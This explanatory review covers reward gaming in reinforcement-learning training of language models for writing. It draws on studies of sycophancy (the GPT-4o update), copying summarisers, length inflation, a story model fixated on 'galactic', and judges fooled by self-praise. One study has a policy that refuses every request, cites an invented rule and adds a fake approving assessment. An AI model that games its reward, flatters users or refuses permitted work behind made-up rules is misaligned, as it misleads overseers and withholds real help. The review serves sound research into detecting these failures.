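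The same rule can reinforce poor writing. If only the text with a score of 3 had passed, the deduction would be 8 and the scores would become 0, 0 and 3. Only the worst-written text would then become more likely. A designer may want this for a strict word limit, but if the checker wrongly fails a good story, training steers the model away from writing like it. When every text in a group fails, the system discards the group.

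The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-32B. Linear weighting rescales the writing score and the pass-or-fail result to a 0–1 scale and averages them.

| Training | WritingBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 83.36% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 80.41% |
| Instruction checks only | 5.73 | 82.77% |
| Linear weighting | 7.13 | 84.04% |
| Group adjustment | 7.93 | 86.65% |

The increase on IFEval from 83.36% to 86.65% amounts to about 16 of its 500 prompts. Much of the writing gain came from a filter that also discards groups whose scores are all very high or all very low. Without the filter, the adjusted model scored 7.34 on WritingBench and 87.14% on IFEval, so the adjustment seems to explain the better instruction following.

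The abstract of the preprint *RLMR* (2025) reports a 72.75% win rate in comparisons by human experts. The results section reports lower win rates on 200 prompts, 45.5% against the model trained only on writing scores and 33.5% against linear weighting. The remaining comparisons include ties, which might explain the higher figure, but the paper doesn't say how that figure was calculated. The raters' guidelines made instruction following part of overall performance, so these wins don't measure prose quality alone.

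### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An added score can also weaken a reward that was working. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

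The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company didn't publish its scores or weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.4 from user ratings, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. Adding the user ratings at half weight gives the honest reply a total of 1.0 and the flattering reply 1.05, so training favours flattery even though the main reward has twice the weight.

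User ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI initially thought that each change had looked beneficial alone but that they may have contributed in combination. It first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

The company's tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Their approval was weak evidence that the new reward was safe, because it measured much the same thing as the thumbs-up ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the other results. Its release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy, and it added one after the withdrawal.

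## What reward gaming is and why it happens

People use "reward gaming" for almost any case in which training raises a score but the writing gets no better. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare two rewards: the proxy, which training uses, and the true reward, which measures what the designer actually wants. Every policy π earns some average reward J under each. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies for which

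$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

The definition concerns averages over everything a policy writes, so one overrated story does not make a proxy hackable. A proxy is hackable if a change in the policy could raise the reward while lowering quality, even if no training run ever makes that change. Gaming happens only when a run makes it. The definition excludes cases where the reward rises and quality stays level.

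### How rarely a proxy is safe

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room equally, but the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is safe if the robot always follows a fixed plan. Any plan that scores higher than another cleans at least one more rewarded room and at worst skips the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off. Rewarding only the attic is not safe, because the robot would score higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

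Even the first proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. A robot that tosses a coin each day, cleaning the attic on heads and doing nothing on tails, averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first robot to the second raises the proxy reward but halves the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, when all stochastic policies are allowed, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same expected reward, which makes it useless for training, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. (The paper's abstract mentions only the first possibility.) Restricting the policies to those that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or to those that are nearly deterministic, does not change this result.

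The simplest version of the proof uses mixtures of policies. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on which policy is best and which is worst. Suppose also that some policy P earns the same proxy reward as a mixture that follows the best policy 70% of the time and the worst 30%, but only the same true reward as a 50–50 mixture. Moving from a 60–40 mixture to P then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, which is reward gaming. To rule this out, both rewards must place every policy at the same point between worst and best, which makes their rankings identical.

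A text generator samples its tokens, so it is a random policy too. However, a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it can represent only a small fraction of all policies, and the theorem does not strictly cover it. For limited sets like this, the paper gives one example that allows a safe proxy and one that does not. For a finite list of policies, a safe and informative proxy always exists, provided that at least two of them behave differently. This result applies when a designer uses a score only to choose among five finished models, although that score may not be a safe one.

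The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect that any practical score for stories could be gamed, but it gives little indication of how likely or serious the gaming would be. A single pair of policies can make a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either one. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for this reason. They recommend treating training on a learned reward as a way to find a policy, which the designer must then check by other means before using.

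### Failures that resemble gaming

If the reward stays low, the policy has failed to learn, as happened when Tambwekar and colleagues trained an event-based story generator without verb clusters. The reward curve is enough to identify this kind of failure.

A plain design error is harder to separate from gaming. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes one from OpenAI, where researchers were training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive tone. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever the human labellers liked least. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.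 The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested giving every labeller a way to stop a run, like the cord on Toyota's assembly lines.

The formal definition does not distinguish this bug from gaming, because a reward with the wrong sign is maximally hackable. In practice, the two differ in when the fault appears. A reversed reward scores ordinary text wrongly from the first batch, so a designer who scored a few samples by hand would find the bug. A gamed reward usually ranks ordinary text reasonably well and fails on the texts that training makes common.

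*AI Finds A Way* (2026) also distinguishes a flawed reward from a badly constrained environment. If an AI judge overrates ornate prose, the reward is flawed and the designer has to change it. If a story contains the line "Score: 10" and the program reads that line as the judge's verdict, the designer has to repair the program, though the judge's criteria may be fine. The paper notes that the boundary is fuzzy because rewards and environments together define the task.

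### Taste and repetition

The definition takes the true reward as given, but people can disagree about what it is. Suppose training produces stories that the judge and most readers prefer but every critic dislikes. This is clearly gaming if the true reward is the critics' opinion, but not if it is the average reader's, because then both the judge's reward and the true reward have risen. The prompted AI prose that Chakrabarty and colleagues tested came close to this case, since general readers leaned towards it and trained writers against it.

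A designer can settle whether a high score reflects reward gaming only by deciding before training whose judgement counts, since choosing afterwards would let the designer call almost any result a success. If the same readers would withdraw their approval after a closer reading, the score has rewarded a mistake in their first judgement rather than a difference in taste.

Repetition can be a problem without being reward gaming. Suppose stories that end at sunrise are slightly better than the alternatives, at 0.72 against 0.70, and the judge scores them correctly. A policy that ends every story at sunrise then raises both the proxy and the true reward. This is not gaming as long as the true reward is computed for each story separately, although someone who reads ten of the stories will tire of the repeated ending.

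The definition can cover this case if the designer counts ten stories for one reader as a single episode. Suppose the first sunrise story is worth 0.72 to that reader and each later one is worth 0.5. The judge gives ten sunrise stories a total of 7.2, but they are worth 5.22 to the reader. Ten varied stories get 7.0 from the judge and are worth 7.0. Switching to the sunrise policy therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. A habit that is harmless in any one story can be gaming when the designer evaluates a collection.

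### Why scorers overrate bad text

A policy can game a reward only if the scorer assigns high scores to some bad outputs. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies three causes: errors in the labels, misleading correlations that occur naturally in the data, and outputs unlike anything in the data.

The experiments used Sudoku puzzles to isolate each cause, because a program can check whether a finished grid is valid. The generator received the first 36 to 80 numbers of a valid grid and had to write the rest. Its reward came from a classifier trained to estimate the probability that the grid was valid.

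In the experiment on label errors, the classifier learned from a million grids, half of them labelled valid. The researchers had mislabelled 500 invalid grids, 0.05% of the total, as valid. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on test data, but it accepted all of 1,000 randomly chosen invalid grids that ended in 7. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of its grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid.

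In the experiment on misleading correlations, nearly all the invalid grids in the data repeated a number in their last nine numbers. The generator learned to avoid these repeats and broke the other rules instead. In the third experiment, every grid in the classifier's data ended in 1. The classifier accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another number.

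| Cause | Classifier's test accuracy | Average reward in training | Valid grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the labels | 99.3% | Above 0.8 | Under 15% |
| Misleading correlation | 99.9% | 0.96 | 7% |
| Outputs unlike the data | 96.5% | Above 0.8 | Under 10% |

The tests contained few or none of the grids that reinforcement learning then made common.

The same causes appeared in real language tasks. Pang and colleagues trained a Chinese-to-English translator with a reward for each token, learned from experts' marks on faulty translations. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of error. During training, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters, and a standard measure of overlap with human translations fell from 23.1 to 21.0 or lower. In another run the translator overused "conduct", writing that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence"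 of a virus, and in a third it overused "in accordance with". The researchers suspect that banning one such expression would lead the policy to exploit another.

In an example of the third cause, a summariser was rewarded when a classifier judged its summary faithful to a set of articles. The classifier had not been trained on any summary shorter than seven tokens. More than 90% of the trained summariser's outputs had at most two tokens, since a summary with almost no content can hardly contradict its sources.

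Pang and colleagues set out to show that these failures can happen, and their experiments with small models do not measure how often they do. All three causes could plausibly arise with stories. A Reddit voter may upvote a story without finishing it, first-person narration may lose votes for reasons unrelated to the prompt, and voters have never rated a story that repeats one sentence forty times. A designer can address the first cause by correcting wrong labels, and the second by balancing the data so that the misleading feature no longer predicts the winner. The third requires new human judgements of what the policy is currently writing, which are effective but expensive.

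### Which flaw a policy finds first

Most scorers have many flaws, and a policy does not exploit all of them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts which flaw a policy will exploit first from two rates that a designer can measure before training. One is how often the starting policy produces a pattern, which matters because GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples. The other is how often the judge wrongly accepts that pattern. Multiplying these two rates by the number of responses in a training step gives the pattern's exposure, which is the expected number of undeserved rewards for that pattern per step.

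The experiment used mathematics problems, and an AI judge compared each answer with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept absurd answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The table uses the experiment's 256 responses per step, but the rates for the three patterns it shows are invented.

| Answer | Policy writes it | Judge accepts it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
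| An opening brace | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 |
| "Thought process:" | 2% | 70% | 3.6 |
| A bare claim to be correct | 4% | 30% | 3.1 |

The brace fools the judge most easily, and the policy writes the bare claim most often, but "Thought process:" is predicted to take over first.

The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rarely wrote such things by itself, and only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched any of the study's 14 patterns. Lyu and colleagues so planted the patterns with brief fine-tuning, at different rates in different runs. They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges, and the policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The pattern with the highest judge acceptance rate came first in 6, and the pattern the policy wrote most often came first in 2. Six further runs used only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of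 its two factors predicted different results. The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six.

In runs with planted patterns, exploitation occurred in 12 of 21 runs on problems that the starting policy rarely solved and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. GRPO's comparison of responses within a group may explain this. If an absurd answer is the only one of eight responses that the judge accepts, its advantage is 2.47. The advantage drops to 0.72 if the judge also accepts four other answers, which is more likely on easy problems.

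Exposure predicts only which flaw the policy exploits first, because it is measured before training. Once one pattern fills most of a group, its acceptance rate becomes the average that other patterns have to beat. A pattern that the judge accepts even more often can then take over if the policy still writes it occasionally, as happened in several runs. A designer who patches the first exploit should therefore measure exposure again.

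To apply the method to stories, the designer would have to know which patterns to look for, and a story can have more than 14 kinds of fault. Because the judge would give graded scores, the designer would also have to replace the acceptance rate with the average number of points by which the judge overrates stories with the pattern. Measuring that requires a better judgement of the stories' quality than the judge's own, while in mathematics a program supplies the right answer. The patterns in the experiment also replaced the whole answer, whereas a stock ending or a strained metaphor can appear in an otherwise good story and combine with other faults.

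Stories may be more exposed to reward gaming than mathematics in one respect, because the starting policies already have strong habits that nobody would need to plant. The model that POLARIS-9B was trained from, for example, already wrote purple prose. If the same reasoning holds, training would first amplify an existing habit that the judge overrates, and a rare trick that fools the judge completely would appear later or not at all. Nobody has yet tested this prediction on fiction with the same controls.

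### Summaries that scored higher and read worse

Researchers ran into these problems in text generation well before chatbots were widely used. In 2017 they usually scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) used a version of ROUGE as the reward for summarising news. Human raters then scored summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

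| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human summaries | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The second row fits the formal definition, with readability as the true reward. The model wrote fragments that happened to match the reference. One summary of a motor race ended "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." and scored 50.0, while the imitation-trained model's summary of the same article scored 41.6. An earlier attempt with a different version of ROUGE produced summaries that ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

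The fix was to keep training on human summaries alongside the reward. This lost almost half of the ROUGE gain but produced the most readable summaries of the three approaches, so the reward was useful as long as another training signal kept the sentences complete.

### The summariser that copied

Ziegler and colleagues replaced the formula with human judgement. Labellers chose the best of four summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on 60,000 of these choices, then trained GPT-2 using its scores. The resulting model mostly copied, taking 71% of its sentences straight from the source when summarising Reddit posts and 98% when summarising news articles. The labellers nevertheless preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news.

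The researchers thought the human summaries were better. The labellers' instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check for accuracy. OpenAI described the labellers' shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it." On the Reddit task, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the labellers less than half the time. Choosing at random would have produced 25% agreement.

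Whether this was gaming depends on whose judgement counts. The model succeeded by the labellers' choices, but by the researchers' standard, training had rewarded a habit of the labellers. The copying model's summaries were also more often accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, they found 26 of the copying model's accurate, but only 8 from a model trained to imitate human summaries.

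Starting reinforcement learning from the imitation-trained model reduced copying to 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news. However, only 11 of 30 Reddit summaries were then accurate, and the labellers liked them less. The researchers concluded that label quality was the main limit. They had collected the labels continuously during training, which made poor work hard to catch, and planned to collect them in batches in future.

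### Length as a route to reward

By 2023, many researchers had noticed that chatbots trained on human preferences gave longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from this added length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on general questions, technical questions and conversation. On general questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The figure was 27% for conversation and 53% for technical questions, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit.

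They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On general questions, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when training used the learned reward. In conversation, the figures were 64% and 63%.

These results suggest that the reward model had learned little beyond length, so its rising score was poor evidence of improvement. They do not show that the longer answers were worse, since a longer answer may contain more information. The AI judges may share the reward model's bias, but length was not all they responded to. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length reward did on general questions, but won only 48% of comparisons.

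No fix worked in all three settings. A stronger KL penalty cut answers to general questions to 120 tokens, but the judges preferred the answers from ordinary training. An explicit length penalty stopped the reward from rising at all in two settings. When the researchers balanced the preference data by length, the reward model's accuracy on general questions fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. Balancing worked better in *LitBench*, whose reward model predicted readers' votes well without relying on length. The bias can also favor short outputs, as in the POLARIS experiment, where short stories scored too well.

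### The wedding parties

Of the early cases, the one closest to fiction writing is the least well documented. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, relays a report that OpenAI had accidentally overtrained a model on a reward for positive sentiment. The model's text ended up describing a wedding party no matter how it began. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model cut the story off with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

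This anecdote is second-hand and comes without the training settings, a count of the affected stories or a description of any fix. The same post opens with a correction, because its author had wrongly assumed for months that another OpenAI model had learned its repetitive habits through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The correction does not directly affect the wedding report, but it is a reason for caution about the post's explanations.

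Published results make the report plausible. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 for positive sentiment without a KL penalty, it wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!" after a passage about love. A sentiment reward does not depend on whether the ending suits the story, so the same cheerful ending can score highest after every opening. If the penalty were strong enough to keep the prose fluent but too weak to keep the plots varied, a model could plausibly settle on ending its stories with weddings. A person who read only one of the stories might see nothing wrong with it.

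## Stories and style trained against learned rewards: the documented failures

The wedding-party report included no measurements. In October 2026, Baldo and colleagues published a detailed account of a similar collapse. They trained a language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to write short stories for prompts from *LitBench*, with the *LitBench* reward model as the only reward. After 200 training steps, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

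### The galactic stories

The reward model had learned from Reddit users' votes, and its scores for the policy's stories rose throughout training. As a second measure of quality, the researchers used EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a test in which a model writes 96 stories and an AI judge scores each one on 22 criteria. The table also includes a second policy trained with added penalties.

| Measure | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalties |
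|---|---|---|
| Highest external score (out of 100) | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Average external score, steps 150–200 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| External score at step 200 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Average reward-model score, steps 150–200 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

When the reward model was the only reward, the external score peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8 while the reward kept rising. That drop probably overstates the damage, because the scores are noisy and the highest one is likely to be high partly by chance. The average over the last 50 steps, which is less noisy, is still 2.9 points below the peak.

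A story about a galactic empire could suit many prompts. The reward model scores each story separately, so it cannot penalize a theme for recurring across stories. The researchers found the repetition by running saved checkpoints of the policy on 971 held-out prompts.

The policy also generates written reasoning before each story. The reward model scores only the story, but the training update covers every token, so it also reinforces the reasoning that precedes a high-scoring story. The share of reasoning that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. The experiment does not show whether naming the forum steered the stories towards what its users upvote or simply accompanied high-scoring stories.

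### Adding penalties during training

The researchers call their remedy Dynalize. It keeps the reward model as the main reward and subtracts points for faults that appear during training:

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the story, and B_t, which the paper calls the buffer, is the list of penalties in force at step t. h_j is 1 if the story shows fault j and 0 otherwise. λ is 0.5, so each fault subtracts half a point.

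Every five steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent stories, two for each of 16 prompts. Labels show which stories the reward model scored above their group's average. GLM 5.2 looks for faults in these stories, since training already discourages whatever is wrong with the others. It can propose a penalty only for a fault it finds in stories for at least two prompts, and a further check rejects proposals that repeat an existing penalty. Each round adds at most one penalty to the buffer.

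A smaller model then checks every new story against the whole list. A penalty leaves the buffer when no sampled story triggers it, but can return later. The proposals run in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for them.

Suppose four stories for one prompt get reward-model scores of 12.4, 12.0, 11.8 and 11.4. The average is 11.9, so the first story has an advantage of +0.5. If it triggers two penalties, its reward falls to 11.4 and the group's average to 11.65. Its advantage is now −0.25, and training makes the story less likely.

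If all four stories trigger the same two penalties, every reward falls by one point and GRPO's subtraction cancels the change. A penalty therefore works only if it is added while some stories still lack the fault. The researchers also applied the method to a model that replies to people in counselling. Without penalties, the share of its replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share also rose until a penalty for that opening entered the buffer.

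The story run produced 15 different penalties, including these:

| Step added | Fault |
|---|---|
| 10 | Dialogue that sounds profound but is circular or contradictory |
| 15 | Garbled words and stray foreign characters |
| 25 | Far greater length than the prompt needs |
| 40 | Stakes that grow to a cosmic scale, as with a sheep that keeps a continent from destruction |
| 50 | A sentimental epilogue that restates the theme |
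| 90 | A line from the prompt repeated as a refrain |
| 95 | A villain or sceptic who gives in after one short speech |
| 135 | A twist in which the hero's guilty act turns out to have saved lives |
| 175 | Invented system logs or official documents in the middle of the story |

Garbled words are a fault in almost any story, but refrains, epilogues and invented documents are legitimate techniques. The descriptions are meant to limit each penalty to the bad cases, such as a refrain that replaces plot development, and the smaller model has to identify those cases.

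None of the 15 penalties mentions the word "galactic" or forbids a recurring theme, though the penalty for cosmic stakes comes closest. The instructions to GLM 5.2 require faults that a judge can recognise in a single story, which rules out sameness across stories.

### How far to trust the improvement

With the penalties, the external score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5, so it still fell, but by less. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the external test, which weakens the evidence for the improvement. The second policy trained for 200 steps against faults that GLM 5.2 had identified, so GLM 5.2 might score its outputs highly for that reason.

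For counselling, the researchers had two other AI judges score the same conversations. At the end of training, the lead was 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 6 with GLM 5.2, and 0.46 and 0.64 with the other judges. The researchers did not repeat this check for stories, and they report no ratings from human readers. The evidence that the first policy declined is stronger, because GLM 5.2 was not used to train that policy and the spread of "galactic" is not a matter of taste.

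### Retraining the reward model

Dynalize subtracts points for the effects of the reward model's flaws but leaves the flaws in place. The counselling experiment also tested correcting the reward model itself. The researchers took replies from the earlier training and paired good ones that triggered no penalties with replies to the same conversation that triggered at least one. They added about 15,000 of these pairs to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model.

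The policy trained on the new reward model failed in the same way. Its counselling score rose and then fell while its reward kept rising. A new run of Dynalize with this reward model found mostly different faults. One was a reply of a single word or fragment, such as "Night.", that closed the conversation without warmth. Many of the original penalties had targeted long-winded replies, so the new pairs may have pushed the reward model too far towards short ones. Another fault, asking several questions at once, came back despite the retraining.

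The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, which didn't show whether the retrained model was harder to game. This was one round of retraining on one task, and further rounds might do better. But the result fits the suspicion of Pang and colleagues that when one exploit is removed, the policy will find another.

In another counselling experiment, the policy conversed with a simulated patient over several turns, so the reward model's input included the policy's earlier replies. This might have made the repetition detectable, but the policy's counselling score still declined.

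### Judges that reason before they score

Another possible defence is a judge that reasons before giving a mark. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with ones that give a mark immediately. The researchers treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its marks from 0 to 9. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate its written reasoning. The researchers then trained policies on the smaller judges' marks and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

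Most policies trained with the immediate judges eventually got close to full marks from their own judge, while the large judge's marks rose at first and then fell. Larger immediate judges delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Giving the judge a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b did not prevent it either.

With the reasoning judges, the large judge's scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. Judged by those scores alone, the reasoning judges seemed to have solved the problem.

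The researchers then read 100 outputs from the most successful policy, which they had trained from Llama-3.1-8B. In all 100, the policy refused the user's request, cited an invented rule against it, and added text written to look like an assessment approving the refusal. The judge gave these responses high marks even though they contained none of the requested writing.

The strategy also worked on a judge not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which an AI judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), but only 39.1% on its difficult technical and practical prompts. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing. Its outputs contained invented requirements, which GPT-4.1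 tended to treat as the user's own.

The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary texts did not predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, an immediate judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9. Yet gpt-oss-120b rated the policy trained against the reasoning judge far higher.

The way the reasoning judges were trained may explain this. When the researchers left out the examples of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the result was ordinary gaming, in which texts scored high with the training judge and low with the large judge. Judges trained on those examples may have picked up the large model's errors along with its way of reasoning, so that both overrated the same texts. This can't be the whole explanation, because the strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which is a separate model.

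The researchers rewrote the large judge's instructions several times to warn it about this pattern, but the judge still missed it. A program that checked whether the output contained a story would probably have caught these refusals, though perhaps not subtler ones.

The experiment shows that an AI judge can give a high creative-writing score to output that contains no creative writing. It doesn't show how often training on an AI judge ends this way, because it used general requests instead of story prompts, and policies trained from two other models did worse on Arena-Hard.

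### Errors in applying a rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a rubric's specific criteria make it harder to game than a single mark, using medical and scientific questions. One AI judge applied the rubric during training, and a panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubric to the policy's responses afterwards.

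Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the policy gained ten points of rubric weight and all three members rejected four of them, this exploitation rate would be 40%. The measure is conservative because it doesn't count criteria that only two members rejected.

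| Training judge | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, most of the new credit late in training was for criteria that the responses did not meet. On a separate medical test, that policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score on that test kept improving.

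The researchers sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three roughly equal groups. The lighthouse story from the rubric example can illustrate them:

- **Part of the criterion is missing.** The criterion asks that the keeper cause the wreck and confess to it. He causes it but never confesses.
- **The judge fills in something unstated.** The criterion asks that the keeper explain why he left the lamp unlit. The story mentions that he was tired, and the judge supplies the explanation.
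- **The match is too loose.** The criterion asks for a wreck caused by the unlit lamp, and the judge accepts any wreck.

The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the proportion of each kind was almost the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. A designer can reduce the first kind by splitting compound criteria into separate ones, which *Rubrics as Rewards* already encourages.

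*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures gaming in a similar way, by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from a different model family.

### Gaps in the rubric itself

Even a perfect judge would not solve the problem if the rubric left out something important. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel of three judges to compare the original medical model with the one trained using the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

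The judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on separate qualities. After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The average medical response became 2.8 times as long.

This may be because the rubrics put 90.2% of their total weight on criteria that reward a response for including something, and 8.6% on criteria that check for errors or unwanted material. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of checks they passed fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. It is much easier to list ten facts that an answer should mention than to list all the ways it could go wrong, so a longer answer can gain more points than it can lose.

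The contrast between the two verdicts may be somewhat exaggerated. When judging without the rubric, the panel had instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate response to a long list with several errors. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they favor one model over the other. The panel's members are also AI models, although their marks on individual criteria agreed with those of medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

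Story rubrics have the same tendency when they reward vivid detail, symbolism and inner thoughts without deducting points for excess. Adding deductions helps only partly, as the purple prose in the POLARIS experiment showed.

### A warning that needs no second judge

A panel of three expensive models is not always available, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a sign of trouble in the policy's own probabilities. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to those responses with and without the rubric.

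Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it. The paper calls the second value minus the first, here −0.3, the self-internalization gap. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of response without the rubric as it would with it. If the policy is mostly learning to fool the judge, the gap need not keep shrinking.

In all four training runs, the gap tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so a designer relying on that score would have kept training. The method has not been tried on stories. It also needs a written rubric to put in the prompt, and a reward model trained on votes, like the one behind the galactic stories, doesn't have one.

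### Planting a flaw to see when the policy finds it

In most training runs, nobody knows exactly when gaming starts, because the judge has several flaws and the true quality is unknown. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the start visible by building a flaw into the reward. One AI judge scored each response with an ordinary rubric. A second judge checked for one particular feature, and any response that had it received a bonus of 0.5.

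They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of prompts, one for instruction following and one for medical questions. The table shows the training step at which both the bonus and the feature had clearly taken hold.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instructions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Never | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
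| A particular format | 301 | Never |

In two of the eight runs, the policy never exploited the flaw. The researchers suspect that it almost never produced the feature by chance in those settings. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a policy has to write a pattern before training can reinforce it.

Among the other six runs, the policy exploited the flaw sooner when good responses were more likely than bad ones to have the feature early in training, because rewarding good responses also reinforced the feature. Self-praise was initially more common in poor responses, so ordinary training discouraged it and the policy took several hundred steps to exploit it. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that a stylistic habit common in good stories could be among the first that training exaggerates.

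The damage extended to other kinds of writing. The original model scored 4.5 on WritingBench. Medical training lowered the score to 4.1 without a planted flaw, and to 3.3 when the training also rewarded self-praise. Scores on Arena-Hard, another AI-judged benchmark, were misleading. The self-praising model from the instruction runs scored 10.5, while the model trained without the flaw scored 8.5. The paper suggests that the benchmark's judge may also favor the habits that training had exaggerated.

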